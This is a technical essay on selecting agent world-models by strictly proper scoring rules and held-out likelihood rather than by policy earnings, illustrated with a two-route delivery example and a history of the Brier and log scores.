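# Choosing world-models by proper scoring rules and held-out likelihood: guarantees and failures

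## Choosing a world-model by its predictions or by its earnings

A world-model is a rule that gives a probability distribution over what an agent will observe, for each situation the agent may be in and each action it may take. A weather model that gives the chance of rain tomorrow is a simple case with no actions. In a traffic model that gives the chance of arriving on time by each of several roads, the action is the choice of road. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent usually gets a policy from a world-model by planning. It works out what each action would bring on average if the model were right, and takes the action that looks best.

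An agent often has several world-models to hand. Different data, different assumptions or different starting points in the fitting lead to different models, and sooner or later two of them disagree about what some action will do. The agent can carry out only one plan at a time, so it needs a rule for deciding which model to trust. (Averaging the models does not remove the need, since something still has to set the weights.)

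One such rule, called reward-tracked selection here, is to try out the policy built on each model and keep the model whose policy earns the most. The other ignores earnings and compares how well the models predict, using a scoring rule, which is a function that assigns a number to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. The two rules can choose different models, because a model whose policy earns a lot must be right about something but may be right about very little.

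### Two routes and three models

Suppose a firm delivers one parcel per trip, and its planner chooses between route A and route B. An on-time delivery pays 1 on route A and 2 on route B, and a late delivery pays nothing. The true chance of arriving on time is 0.95 on A and 0.80 on B, so the average earnings per trip are 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on A and 0.80 × 2 = 1.60 on B. Route B therefore earns 0.65 more per trip on average, even though its deliveries are late more often.

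The planner has three world-models. All three assign A the correct 0.95 chance of an on-time delivery, and they differ only about B. The model named True assigns B the correct chance of 0.80, Pessimist assigns it 0.30, and Optimist assigns it 0.995, or one late delivery in two hundred.

The planner uses each model to compute what route B should earn and compares that with the 0.95 it expects from A. The figure for B is 1.60 with True and 1.99 with Optimist, so with either model the planner sends the van along B, where it actually earns 1.60. With Pessimist the figure is 0.60, so the van takes A and earns 0.95. The table adds a second kind of planner, which refuses any route on which the model gives the van less than a 0.9 chance of arriving on time.

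| Model | Chance given to B | Route, ordinary planner | Real average earnings | Route, planner with a 0.9 floor | Real average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | B | 1.60 | A | 0.95 |
| Pessimist | 0.30 | A | 0.95 | A | 0.95 |
| Optimist | 0.995 | B | 1.60 | B | 1.60 |

### Why earnings are a poor guide to accuracy

With the ordinary planner, earnings reveal Pessimist's error over enough trips, but they may not on a single trip, where ordinary noise has not averaged out. If one van follows True and another follows Pessimist, and lateness on one road is independent of lateness on the other, then Pessimist's van earns more whenever B is late and A is on time, which happens with probability 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19.

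No number of trips will separate True from Optimist. The two models lead to the same policy, and the same policy has the same earnings. If the firm gives each model its own van for a hundred trips, the vans will probably come home with somewhat different totals, but the difference is luck, and a rule that keeps the higher earner is as likely to keep Optimist as True. Yet the trips themselves contain plain evidence against Optimist. About twenty of the hundred deliveries on B will be late, where Optimist's figure implies one in two hundred. Put in money, Optimist implies takings of about 199 and the van brings in about 160. Reward-tracked selection misses this because it compares one van's takings with another's and never with what the model predicted. (A firm that did make the second comparison would already be scoring predictions.)

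Earnings constrain the model very little. B looks better than A whenever the model gives B a chance above 0.475, since twice that chance then exceeds 0.95. Every model above this threshold earns 1.60, and every model below it earns 0.95. So a model that gives B a chance of 0.50 earns exactly as much as the true model, even though it is badly wrong.

The line also moves when the payments change. If B pays 1.1 instead of 2 and nothing else changes, a van on B earns 0.88 on average, so A becomes the better road. True and Pessimist both choose A and earn 0.95. Optimist still values B at nearly 1.1, so it chooses B and earns 0.88. Optimist earned 0.65 more per trip than Pessimist at the old rates but earns 0.07 less at the new ones, although neither model's probabilities have changed. Whichever of these two false models one considers less accurate, some set of payments makes it earn more than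 the other.

So far a false model has at best tied with True, because the ordinary planner takes whatever looks most profitable. Given the true probabilities, that planner makes the best possible choice, so no false number can improve on it. Many real planners have other rules built in, and the 0.9 floor is a mild example. The planner with the floor rejects B and earns 0.95 when it uses the true probability, but accepts B and earns 1.60 when it uses Optimist's 0.995. The false model now earns 0.65 more per trip, and longer testing makes the firm more certain of the wrong model. If the firm generated many variants of its models and kept the top earners, it would keep only models that give B at least 0.9, which would exclude True.

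The floor was meant to keep late deliveries to at most one in ten. With Optimist, one in five is late, even though the floor is met according to the planner's own figures. If only the takings matter, the floor may be a bad rule and Optimist a lucky correction to it, but firms have reasons for such floors. For example, a late parcel of medicine does harm that the payment for the trip doesn't reflect.

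Meteorologists have long distinguished these two kinds of merit. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated the quality of forecasts, their correspondence with the observations, from their value, the benefit decision makers get from using them. His third kind of goodness, consistency, is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really thinks. In these terms, True and Optimist differ in quality but have equal value to the ordinary planner. For the planner with the floor, the lower-quality forecasts have more value.

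### Scoring the predictions instead

The alternative is to ignore earnings and score the models' predictions directly. For each trip, we record the probability that each model gives to an on-time arrival, then score it against what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the standard way to compare two forecasters, which is to average each one's scores over the same occasions and prefer the one with the better average. The scoring rule should be strictly proper, which means that the expected score is best only when the prediction equals the true distribution of the outcome.

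This is attractive for choosing a world-model because the expected score depends only on the forecast and the distribution of outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel write it as *S*(*P*, *Q*), the average score when a forecaster states the distribution *P* and the outcomes follow *Q*. It does not depend on the payment on route B, the planner's floor or the road the van would have taken. Doubling the pay on both routes doubles every figure in the earnings columns of the table, and removing the second planner's floor raises True's earnings with that planner from 0.95 to 1.60, but neither change alters the expected scores on a fixed set of trips.

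A selection rule is accuracy-preserving if a less accurate model gains no expected advantage from what its policy earns. Reward-tracked selection fails this test both with the 0.9 floor, where Optimist beats True, and without it, as the change in the price list showed. Selection by a strictly proper score passes if (1) the agent does not select the scored data, (2) the predictions influence neither the outcomes nor the decisions, and (3) the score covers everything in the model that the planner uses.

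All three can break down on a two-road delivery round. Suppose the firm scores its models only on its own trips, and the planner currently uses Pessimist, so every van takes A. All three models give A 0.95, so they receive identical scores under any scoring rule, however long the firm continues, and Pessimist's mistake about B never affects its score. The same limit is explicit in Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem on conditional forecasts (forecasts that give a separate distribution for each situation), where the best expected score identifies the right distribution only for situations that occur in the data.

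*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of heavy traffic that leads drivers to change their routes, and so changes the traffic it predicted. A forecast can also affect which road the van takes without changing the roads themselves. For forecasts of what would happen under each of several actions, the paper distinguishes two ways of being correct. A forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that then have no chance. By this definition, Pessimist's forecast is observationally correct when the planner follows it, because its only error is about a road that nobody will drive.

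As for coverage, suppose the planner also uses the models to predict breakages, but the firm's test records only arrival times. A model can then predict anything about breakages and still have a perfect test record. If an optimistic prediction about breakages leads the planner to choose the more lucrative road, the test provides no evidence against that prediction.

### Where the method comes from

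Scoring rules of this kind come from weather forecasting, where the concern was how human forecasters would respond to being scored. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that his profession had argued for more than half a century about how to check forecasts. He reported two complaints. The forecasts that do best under an official score may not be the most useful, and a forecaster who knows the score may start "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecasts score well than to work out the weather. Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 for the class of weather that occurred and 0 for the others. Summed over the classes and averaged over occasions, this score ranges from 0 for perfect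 forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. The version usually used today for yes-or-no events counts only one class, which halves the score.

Brier illustrated the score with ten forecasts of rain or no rain, on occasions when it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have scored 0.42 by giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time, or 0.44 by giving 0.2. Predicting "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would have scored 0.60. That last forecaster would look respectable in a simple count of hits, with seven right out of ten, and Brier wanted to remove the incentive for this sort of gaming.

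I. J. Good arrived at a different score through decision theory. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted as Good 1992), he suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit that paper with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to clearly state the general idea behind both scores, in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his real probabilities. McCarthy had then added a further requirement. The weatherman can run experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to run exactly those the client would run if the client were paying for them and making the decision. The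 solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather.

That solution ties the forecaster's reward to earnings, so it has the weakness already described for the two routes. A forecaster who owned the delivery firm would gain nothing by misstating the chance for B, but would also have no reason to report 0.80 rather than 0.995, because either number sends the van the same way. McCarthy also wrote in his letter that a reader named Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper for the case of only two possible weathers, and that he himself had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was at issue. The delivery example also has two possible outcomes, on time or late, but it does not depend on that paper, because the Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper for yes-or-no outcomes.

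The 1956 paper's more important assumption here, quoted by Boeken and colleagues, is that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays him can influence the event. A weatherman in 1956 easily met this condition. Most later work on scoring rules has kept the assumption, as Boeken and colleagues point out, usually without stating it as carefully as McCarthy did. But an agent that uses its own forecasts to choose its actions can influence the events it forecasts.

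In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. In the same year *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalized McCarthy's description of which scoring rules are proper. Most later writers cite the version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Waghmare and Ziegel note that forecasting sites now use proper scoring rules to evaluate their participants, with Good Judgement Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

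Philip Dawid was largely responsible for extending the grading of forecasters to statistical models. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) set out what he called the prequential approach, which turns a method of inference into a forecasting system and judges it by its sequence of one-step-ahead forecasts. Each forecast may use everything that came before it, but nothing from the outcome it predicts. The delivery firm could evaluate its three models this way from the first morning by recording the probability each gives for the chosen road before the van leaves. The log would still contain only the roads that the vans had driven.

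## Which scoring rule to use and what it guarantees

Suppose the firm learns every day whether route B was running on time, whichever road its own van took. It can then score each model by comparing the probability the model gave for B with what happened. Some scoring functions that look reasonable would choose the wrong model. One gives each model a score equal to the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. True then gets 0.80 when B is on time and 0.20 when B is late, while Optimist gets 0.995 and 0.005. Since B is on time four days in five, True averages 0.68 and Optimist 0.797. The false model therefore scores higher on average, and more data only make its lead more certain.

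Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and say it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. A forecaster does best under it by exaggerating, putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. Scoring by the absolute distance between probability and outcome has a similar flaw. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on one colour and by 1/3 on each of the others, 4/3 in total. Giving all three colours a probability of 0 is absurd, but it counts as more accurate because the total error is only 1.

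### Proper and strictly proper scores

With *S*(*P*, *Q*) again standing for the expected score of *P* when outcomes follow *Q*, and with higher scores better, a scoring rule is proper when

*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*)

for every *P* and *Q* in the class of distributions under consideration. It is strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if *P* = *Q*. For the Brier score, where lower is better, the inequality turns round. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which forecast is best.

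A simple count of hits, like the one in Brier's rain example, is proper because naming the outcome that really is most likely gives the highest expected count. But it is not strictly proper. True and Optimist both predict "on time" for B every day, so both average 0.80, and the score can't separate them any more than earnings could.

The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Number the possible outcomes *i*, and let *q*ᵢ be the true probability of each and *p*ᵢ the stated one. The stated distribution has an expected log score of Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and the true distribution has Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ. The stated distribution therefore falls short by

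Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

which is the KL divergence. It remains to show that this is never negative. For any positive *x*, ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Setting *x* = *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ for each outcome that can happen gives Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) ≤ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ). The right-hand side is at most zero, because the *q*ᵢ add up to 1 and the *p*ᵢ to no more than 1. So the shortfall is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if every *p*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ. On route B, True expects 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500 and Pessimist 0.8 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.7 = −1.035, so Pessimist's KL divergence is 0.534 nats per trip.

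For the Brier score the proof is a line of algebra. If the event has true probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared error (*p* − *q*)² is zero only at *p* = *q*. True therefore scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 on B, and Pessimist scores 0.160 + 0.50² = 0.410.

If the true model is among the candidates, its expected score is better than that of any candidate that gives different probabilities for the scored outcomes. Its average score will also be better once there are enough trips to outweigh sampling error. Propriety does not determine how the other candidates rank against each other.

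### The convex curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and the same geometric picture describes them all, as Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. If the forecast is fixed, say at Pessimist's 0.30, and the true probability *q* of "on time" varies, the expected score is *q* times the score for "on time" plus (1 − *q*) times the score for "late", which is a straight line in *q*. Each possible forecast has its own line. The best expected score at each *q* is the height of the highest line there, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex (it never bends downwards).

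Call this upper edge *G*. In a proper score the topmost line at *q* belongs to the forecast *q* itself, so the line for forecast *p* touches *G* at *p* and lies on or below it everywhere else. In other words, it is a tangent. Gneiting and Raftery prove that this works in both directions: apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when its scores come from a convex function in this way, and strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex. For a yes-or-no event the formulas are

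*S*(*p*, 1) = *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*) and *S*(*p*, 0) = *G*(*p*) − *p* *G*′(*p*),

where 1 means that the event happens, 0 that it doesn't, and *G*′ is the slope. Savage had given the representation in 1971 in a form he himself described as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supply a rigorous version.

For the Brier score, with its sign flipped so that higher is better, the curve is *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p*. At Pessimist's forecast of 0.30, the curve's height is −0.21 and its slope is −0.4. The tangent there reaches −0.21 − 0.4 × 0.50 = −0.41 at the true probability of 0.80, which is Pessimist's expected score. The curve's height at 0.80 is −0.16, which is True's expected score, so Pessimist's error lowers its expected score by 0.25. For the log score, the curve is *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and the gap between the curve and the tangent is the KL divergence. The score that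 counts hits has a V-shaped curve made of two straight pieces. All forecasts on the same piece share a tangent, so this score doesn't distinguish 0.80 from 0.995.

### Calibration is only part of the score

Proper scores reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. Suppose the 0.80 for B is an average over the week, and B is on time with probability 0.90 on the five weekdays and 0.55 on the two weekend days. A model that forecasts 0.80 every day is perfectly calibrated, since B is on time on 80% of days. Its expected Brier score is 0.160, where lower is better. A model that forecasts 0.90 on weekdays and 0.55 at weekends is also calibrated, and its expected score is (5 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.2475)/7 = 0.135.

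The standard decomposition accounts for the difference. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel give, with lower scores better, the expected score is miscalibration minus discrimination (also called resolution) plus uncertainty. For the Brier score, let *c* be the frequency with which B is on time on the days that receive a given forecast *p*, and let *b* be its frequency over all days. Then

expected score = average of (*p* − *c*)² − average of (*c* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

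The miscalibration term measures the distance between the model's forecast probabilities and how often the event happens on the days it gives those forecasts. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort the days into groups in which the event happens at different frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the road, so it is the same for every model.

| Forecast for B | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
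|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 weekdays, 0.55 weekends | 0 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| 0.95 weekdays, 0.45 weekends | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.140 |

The model in the last row distinguishes weekends from weekdays but exaggerates the difference. Its forecast never matches the true probability on any day, and it is uncalibrated. It still scores better than the calibrated model in the first row, because distinguishing weekends from weekdays improves its score more than the exaggeration harms it. Anyone who selected on calibration alone would choose the first model instead.

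Resolution also has practical value. If A stays at 0.95 all week and the model gives B 0.80 every day, the planner with the 0.9 floor always rejects B and earns 0.95 a trip. With the day-by-day model, it takes B on weekdays and A at weekends, earns about 1.56 a trip, and keeps late deliveries to one in ten or fewer.

Because the uncertainty term depends on how hard the situations are to predict, Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If the firm scored the constant 0.80 forecast on weekdays only, it would get 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. If it scored the exactly correct weekend forecast on weekends only, it would get 0.2475. The worse forecast would get the better score because weekdays are easier to predict. Meteorologists have tried to correct for difficulty with skill scores, which divide a forecast's improvement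 over some reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. But such a ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier version, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem mainly affects small samples.

### Why a model cannot judge itself

The inequality that defines propriety holds whether or not *Q* is the true distribution. If *Q* is a model's distribution, that model has the best expected score under its own probabilities. For example, Pessimist gives B a 0.3 probability of being on time. Under that probability, Pessimist's expected log score on B is 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.611, and True's is 0.3 ln 0.8 + 0.7 ln 0.2 = −1.194. Under True's probability of 0.8, the expected scores are −1.035 for Pessimist and −0.500 for True. Each model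 would also come first under its own probabilities with any other strictly proper score.

The comparison therefore has to use outcomes that none of the models produced. If an agent short of real data scores the candidates on imaginary trips generated from its current model, the current model always wins given enough trips, whatever the roads are really like. Choosing the model with the best expected score under its own probabilities also fails, because this selects the most confident model. Those expected scores are −0.031 for Optimist, −0.500 for True and −0.611 for Pessimist, so Optimist would be chosen.

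Philosophers call this property immodesty, and many of them count it as a virtue. Levinstein points out that someone whose beliefs lacked it would assign credence (degree of belief) *x* to a proposition while thinking that some other credence would be at least as accurate. He compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it". The philosopher James Joyce used measures of accuracy to argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, because any set of credences that breaks them is less accurate, however the world turns out, than some set that obeys them. According to Levinstein, that argument and nearly all similar ones in the literature work only if the measure is strictly proper.

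Levinstein also thinks that the requirement is hard to justify from the idea of accuracy alone. Accuracy is supposed to be closeness to the truth, yet two of the most common measures of distance, absolute and Euclidean, are improper. By Euclidean distance, a person who is 90% sure of something would expect to be more accurate if they were certain. He cites Allan Gibbard for further doubts of this kind. The objection has less force when the aim is to choose a world-model. The firm can adopt a strictly proper score because it wants the true model to win if it is among the candidates, without having to hold that every reasonable measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. But under such a score, every model has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from its own probabilities, so the firm can't count this as evidence for any particular model.

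### A score is an average over decisions

Levinstein's own justification for proper scores is practical. Someone who gives rain a 0.3 chance may later have to decide whether to bring an umbrella, drive or walk, or accept a bet, and they don't yet know which decision they will face. The less accurate their credence, the more likely they are to choose wrongly. They can therefore value the credence by its average loss over the decisions they might face. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, for yes-or-no events and under mild conditions, averages of this kind are exactly the proper scores.

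The two routes already have the form that the theorem needs. If an on-time delivery on B pays *r*, the ordinary planner takes B whenever the model's probability exceeds the threshold *t* = 0.95/*r*. At a payment of 2 the threshold is 0.475. Measured in units of *r*, turning down B on a day when it would have been on time costs 1 − *t*, and taking B on a day when it is late costs *t*. Now let the payment vary, so that every threshold between 0 and 1 can occur, and give each threshold a weight *w*(*t*) that reflects how much it matters. A model that says *p* when the truth is *q* makes the wrong choice only at thresholds between *p* and *q*, and at each of those it loses |*q* − *t*| on average. Its total loss against the true model is therefore

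∫ |*q* − *t*| *w*(*t*) d*t*, taken over the thresholds between *p* and *q*.

The weight *w* is the second derivative of *G*, so *G* curves most at the decision thresholds with the most weight. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives threshold *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at one half, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. A score is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight.

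*Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) describes a proper score as the payoff of a rational decision maker who is assisted by the prediction. By that description, the ordinary planner's earnings are a proper score with all the weight on the threshold 0.475. They are not a strictly proper score, because no other threshold has any weight, so True and Optimist tie. The planner with the 0.9 floor doesn't make the best use of the probabilities, so its earnings aren't a proper score, and Optimist can beat True. A strictly proper score in effect tests a model on all the payments the firm might face, including those it has never been offered.

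The theorem also shows that choosing a score means choosing how much weight to give each decision threshold. Levinstein thinks the right score for an agent depends on the decisions it expects to face, and that any proper score could be right in some context. Most philosophers in the accuracy literature prefer a single correct rule, usually the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. But if an agent knows something about its future decisions, it is hard to see why it should give equal weight to thresholds it will never meet.

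### When every candidate is false

If True is among the candidates, the choice of weights hardly matters, because True has no loss at any threshold. In practice, the candidates rarely include the true model, so suppose the firm has only Pessimist and Optimist.

| Model | Chance given to B | Log score on B | Brier score on B | Earnings, B pays 2 | Earnings, B pays 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | −0.500 | 0.160 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
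| Pessimist | 0.30 | −1.035 | 0.410 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Optimist | 0.995 | −1.064 | 0.198 | 1.60 | 0.88 |

The log score ranks Pessimist slightly ahead of Optimist, while the Brier score ranks Optimist far ahead. Both scores are strictly proper and both figures are exact expectations, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. At the current payment of 2, the log score selects the model with the worse policy.

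Schervish's thresholds explain why the Brier and log scores disagree. Pessimist leads to the wrong choice at thresholds from 0.30 to 0.80, which correspond to payments on B between about 1.19 and 3.17. Optimist does so only from 0.80 to 0.995, or payments between about 0.95 and 1.19. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so Pessimist's wider range of mistakes gives it a much larger loss. The log score gives so much weight to thresholds near 1 that Optimist's loss is slightly larger. The Brier score does not always pick the better policy, however. At a payment of 1.1, Pessimist's policy earns more than Optimist's, but the Brier score still favors Optimist.

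The log ranking is also sensitive to small changes in a forecast. Optimist's forecast is wrong by almost twenty percentage points, but changing it by half a point, from one late delivery in two hundred to one in a hundred, would raise its log score to −0.929 and move it ahead of Pessimist.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives two conditions that, when both hold, make all suitable loss functions rank forecasters the same way. The first is that all the forecasters use correctly specified models with no estimation error. The second is that their information is nested, which means that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows. The constant 0.80 and the day-by-day forecast meet both conditions, since each is exactly right given the information it uses, and the day-by-day forecast uses the day of the week while the constant uses nothing. The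 day-by-day forecast wins under the Brier score, as shown above, and also under the log score, −0.429 against −0.500.

Patton shows analytically and in simulations that the agreement generally breaks down once models are misspecified, parameters contain estimation error, or the models' information isn't nested. The last case can arise even with two well-made models. If one uses the day of the week and the other uses the weather, each may be right given its information, and two proper scores can still rank them differently. An agent that fits several world-models to limited data will usually be in at least one of these situations. Waghmare and Ziegel accept the consequence that imperfect forecasts have no ranking independent of the score, so the user has to choose a score relevant to the application.

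With enough data, the log score selects the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the Brier score selects the one with the smallest average squared error in probability. When a firm runs both and they agree, the result depends less on the choice of weights. When they disagree, as they do here, the winner is best only for a certain range of decisions, so it makes sense to check whether the agent's decisions fall in that range.

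### The case for the log score and the case for the Brier score

When there are three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only smooth proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. If a local score gives *s*(*p*ᵢ) when outcome *i* happens, a forecaster maximizing the expected score Σ *q*ᵢ *s*(*p*ᵢ) will shift probability between two outcomes until *q*ᵢ *s*′(*p*ᵢ) is the same for both. If the score is proper, this must hold at *p* = *q*, so *x* *s*′(*x*) must have the same value for any two probabilities that can occur together. With three or more outcomes, that forces *x* *s*′(*x*) to be constant, which is true only of a logarithm. With two outcomes, the condition only links *x* to 1 − *x*, and the Brier score and many others also satisfy it.

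José Bernardo, who proved the general result in 1979, thought scientific reporting needed locality, meaning that only the probability attached to a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. If a world-model predicts arrival times in minutes, a forecast centred ten minutes from the actual arrival seems better than one centred two hours away, but the log score may give both the same very poor score. The continuous ranked probability score, designed for such cases, applies the Brier score to the question "will the van have arrived by time *x*?" for every *x* and adds up the results, so forecasts that come close score better.

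Another advantage of the log score, for a world-model that predicts long sequences, is that the score of a sequence is the sum of the scores of its steps. This is because the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The firm therefore gets the same total whether it scores a morning's deliveries one at a time or all at once. That total is the log-likelihood, which statisticians maximize when they fit models in the classical way.

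The main objection to the log score is that its penalty has no upper limit. As Frongillo and Kash note, a forecaster who gives an event probability 0 receives minus infinity if the event happens. A fourth model that said B was never late would be eliminated after the first late delivery, however good its other predictions were. Even Optimist loses 5.3 points on every late day. Measured against True, one late delivery wipes out what Optimist gains on about seventeen punctual ones under the log score, compared with about nine under the Brier score. This severity is useful if calling a real danger impossible is the worst thing a model can do, but it also means that a single clerical error in the records can eliminate a good model. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event never exceeds 1, so no single record can do that much damage.

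The log score can also go wrong when a continuous density is scored on rounded data. If the firm records arrivals in whole minutes, a model can get a high score by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on the whole minutes. The score then rewards the model for fitting the firm's rounding. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probability that the model assigns to each recorded minute removes the problem.

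The log score is therefore the more natural default for models of long sequences with clean data, provided that every model gives some probability to every outcome that can occur. The Brier score is safer for yes-or-no events with unreliable records, but it is weak on rare events. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.0001 to an accident whose true probability is 0.01. On average, it scores worse than the true probability by less than 0.0001 per trip under the Brier score, but by about 0.036 under the log score. If the accident is serious enough that a one-in-a-hundred chance should change the route, the Brier score barely penalizes the model's most important error.

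### Scores designed for a particular decision

Some recent work derives the score from the decision. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, consider a search in which someone tests possibilities one at a time until they find the right one, as a doctor does with diagnoses. Testing in descending order of probability divided by cost gives the lowest average cost. Two forecasts can give the true answer the same probability and still lead to very different searches, depending on how they spread the rest. Suppose a lost parcel is in the first of three depots, which all cost the same to search. One forecast gives the depots probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. Both have a log score of ln 0.40, but a driver using the second forecast goes to the wrong depot first.

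Flores and colleagues score a forecast by the expected cost of testing wrong answers before the right one, averaged over random testing costs. They prove that this score is strictly proper. On the example, it gives 0.19 to the even forecast and 0.27 to the lopsided one, where lower is better. In a comparison of 597 medical image classifiers, their scores tracked a separate model of diagnostic costs better than the standard metrics did. They also point out that Schervish's result does not extend in general to more than two outcomes, because proper scores then no longer always break down into a simple set of elementary decisions. The account in terms of thresholds is therefore specific to yes-or-no events.

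Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, proposes a different requirement, that every forecast whose top choice is correct should score better than every forecast whose top choice is wrong. With three or more outcomes, neither the Brier score nor the log score ensures this. Under Brier's original sum over all classes, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 scores 0.520 when the second outcome happens, while some forecasts with the correct top choice score as badly as 0.653. Ahmadian derives the smallest extra penalty on wrong top choices that removes this overlap, and shows that the penalized score stays strictly proper if ties are broken in a fixed order. The experiments don't show that the penalty improves model selection. The apparent gains with ten classes were not distinguishable from noise and did not recur with forty-seven classes, and the intended control turned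 out to have the property being tested.

The delivery firm could make its own decision-aware score. Adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives another strictly proper score, so the firm could take the log score on B and add a twentieth of what the ordinary planner would earn at the current payments. True still comes first, with −0.420. Optimist now gets −0.984 and Pessimist −0.987, which reverses their order and puts the false model with the better policy ahead. But Optimist overtakes Pessimist only because its policy earns more, and accuracy-preserving selection was meant to exclude that advantage. If the payment on B falls to 1.1, the same formula puts Pessimist ahead again.

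## Comparing models on held-out data

Calculating the expected scores above required the true chance of 0.80, which the firm does not know. It must estimate those scores from a log of whether B ran on time each day. Suppose again that the firm learns how B ran every day, whichever road its van took, so the planner does not influence which days enter the log.

In the usual procedure, the firm fits the models to one part of the log and sets aside the rest, the held-out data, until the fitting is over. Each model then gives a probability for every held-out day, and the firm scores all the models on the same days. To compare two models, it subtracts one model's score from the other's on each of the *n* days. The mean difference estimates the gap between their expected scores. The firm should report this mean with its standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences.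 The models True, Pessimist and Optimist need no fitting, so every day since somebody wrote their numbers down counts as held out.

Scoring models on the same days removes differences in difficulty, such as between weekdays and weekends, but it doesn't always make the comparison less noisy. True and Optimist both score well when B is on time, so the standard deviation of their difference is 1.56 nats on shared days and would be 2.19 on separate days. Pessimist scores best exactly when True scores worst, so the standard deviation of their difference is 0.89 nats on shared days and would be 0.65 on separate days. A firm that ignored the pairing of True and Pessimist would underestimate the standard error by about a quarter.

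### Why likelihood on the fitting data favours flexible models

Suppose the firm fits two more models, one with a single number for B and the other with seven, one for each day of the week. The first model is the second with all seven numbers set equal, so after fitting by maximum likelihood, the second can't have a lower likelihood on the data used for the fit. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that maximum likelihood never gives a reason to choose a constraint, because the constrained model is a special case of a freer one.

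If B's chance is 0.80 every day, the six extra numbers fit only noise. With plenty of data, they raise the log-likelihood on the fitting data by about half a nat each, or three nats in total, and lower the expected score on a fresh log of the same length by about as much. With little data, the expected score falls further. In four weeks each weekday occurs four times, and the chance that B is on time on all four is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so the seven-number model typically gives on-time delivery a probability of 1 on about three days of the week. The model scores perfectly on those days in the fitting data, but the first late delivery on one of them in new data gives it a log score of minus infinity.

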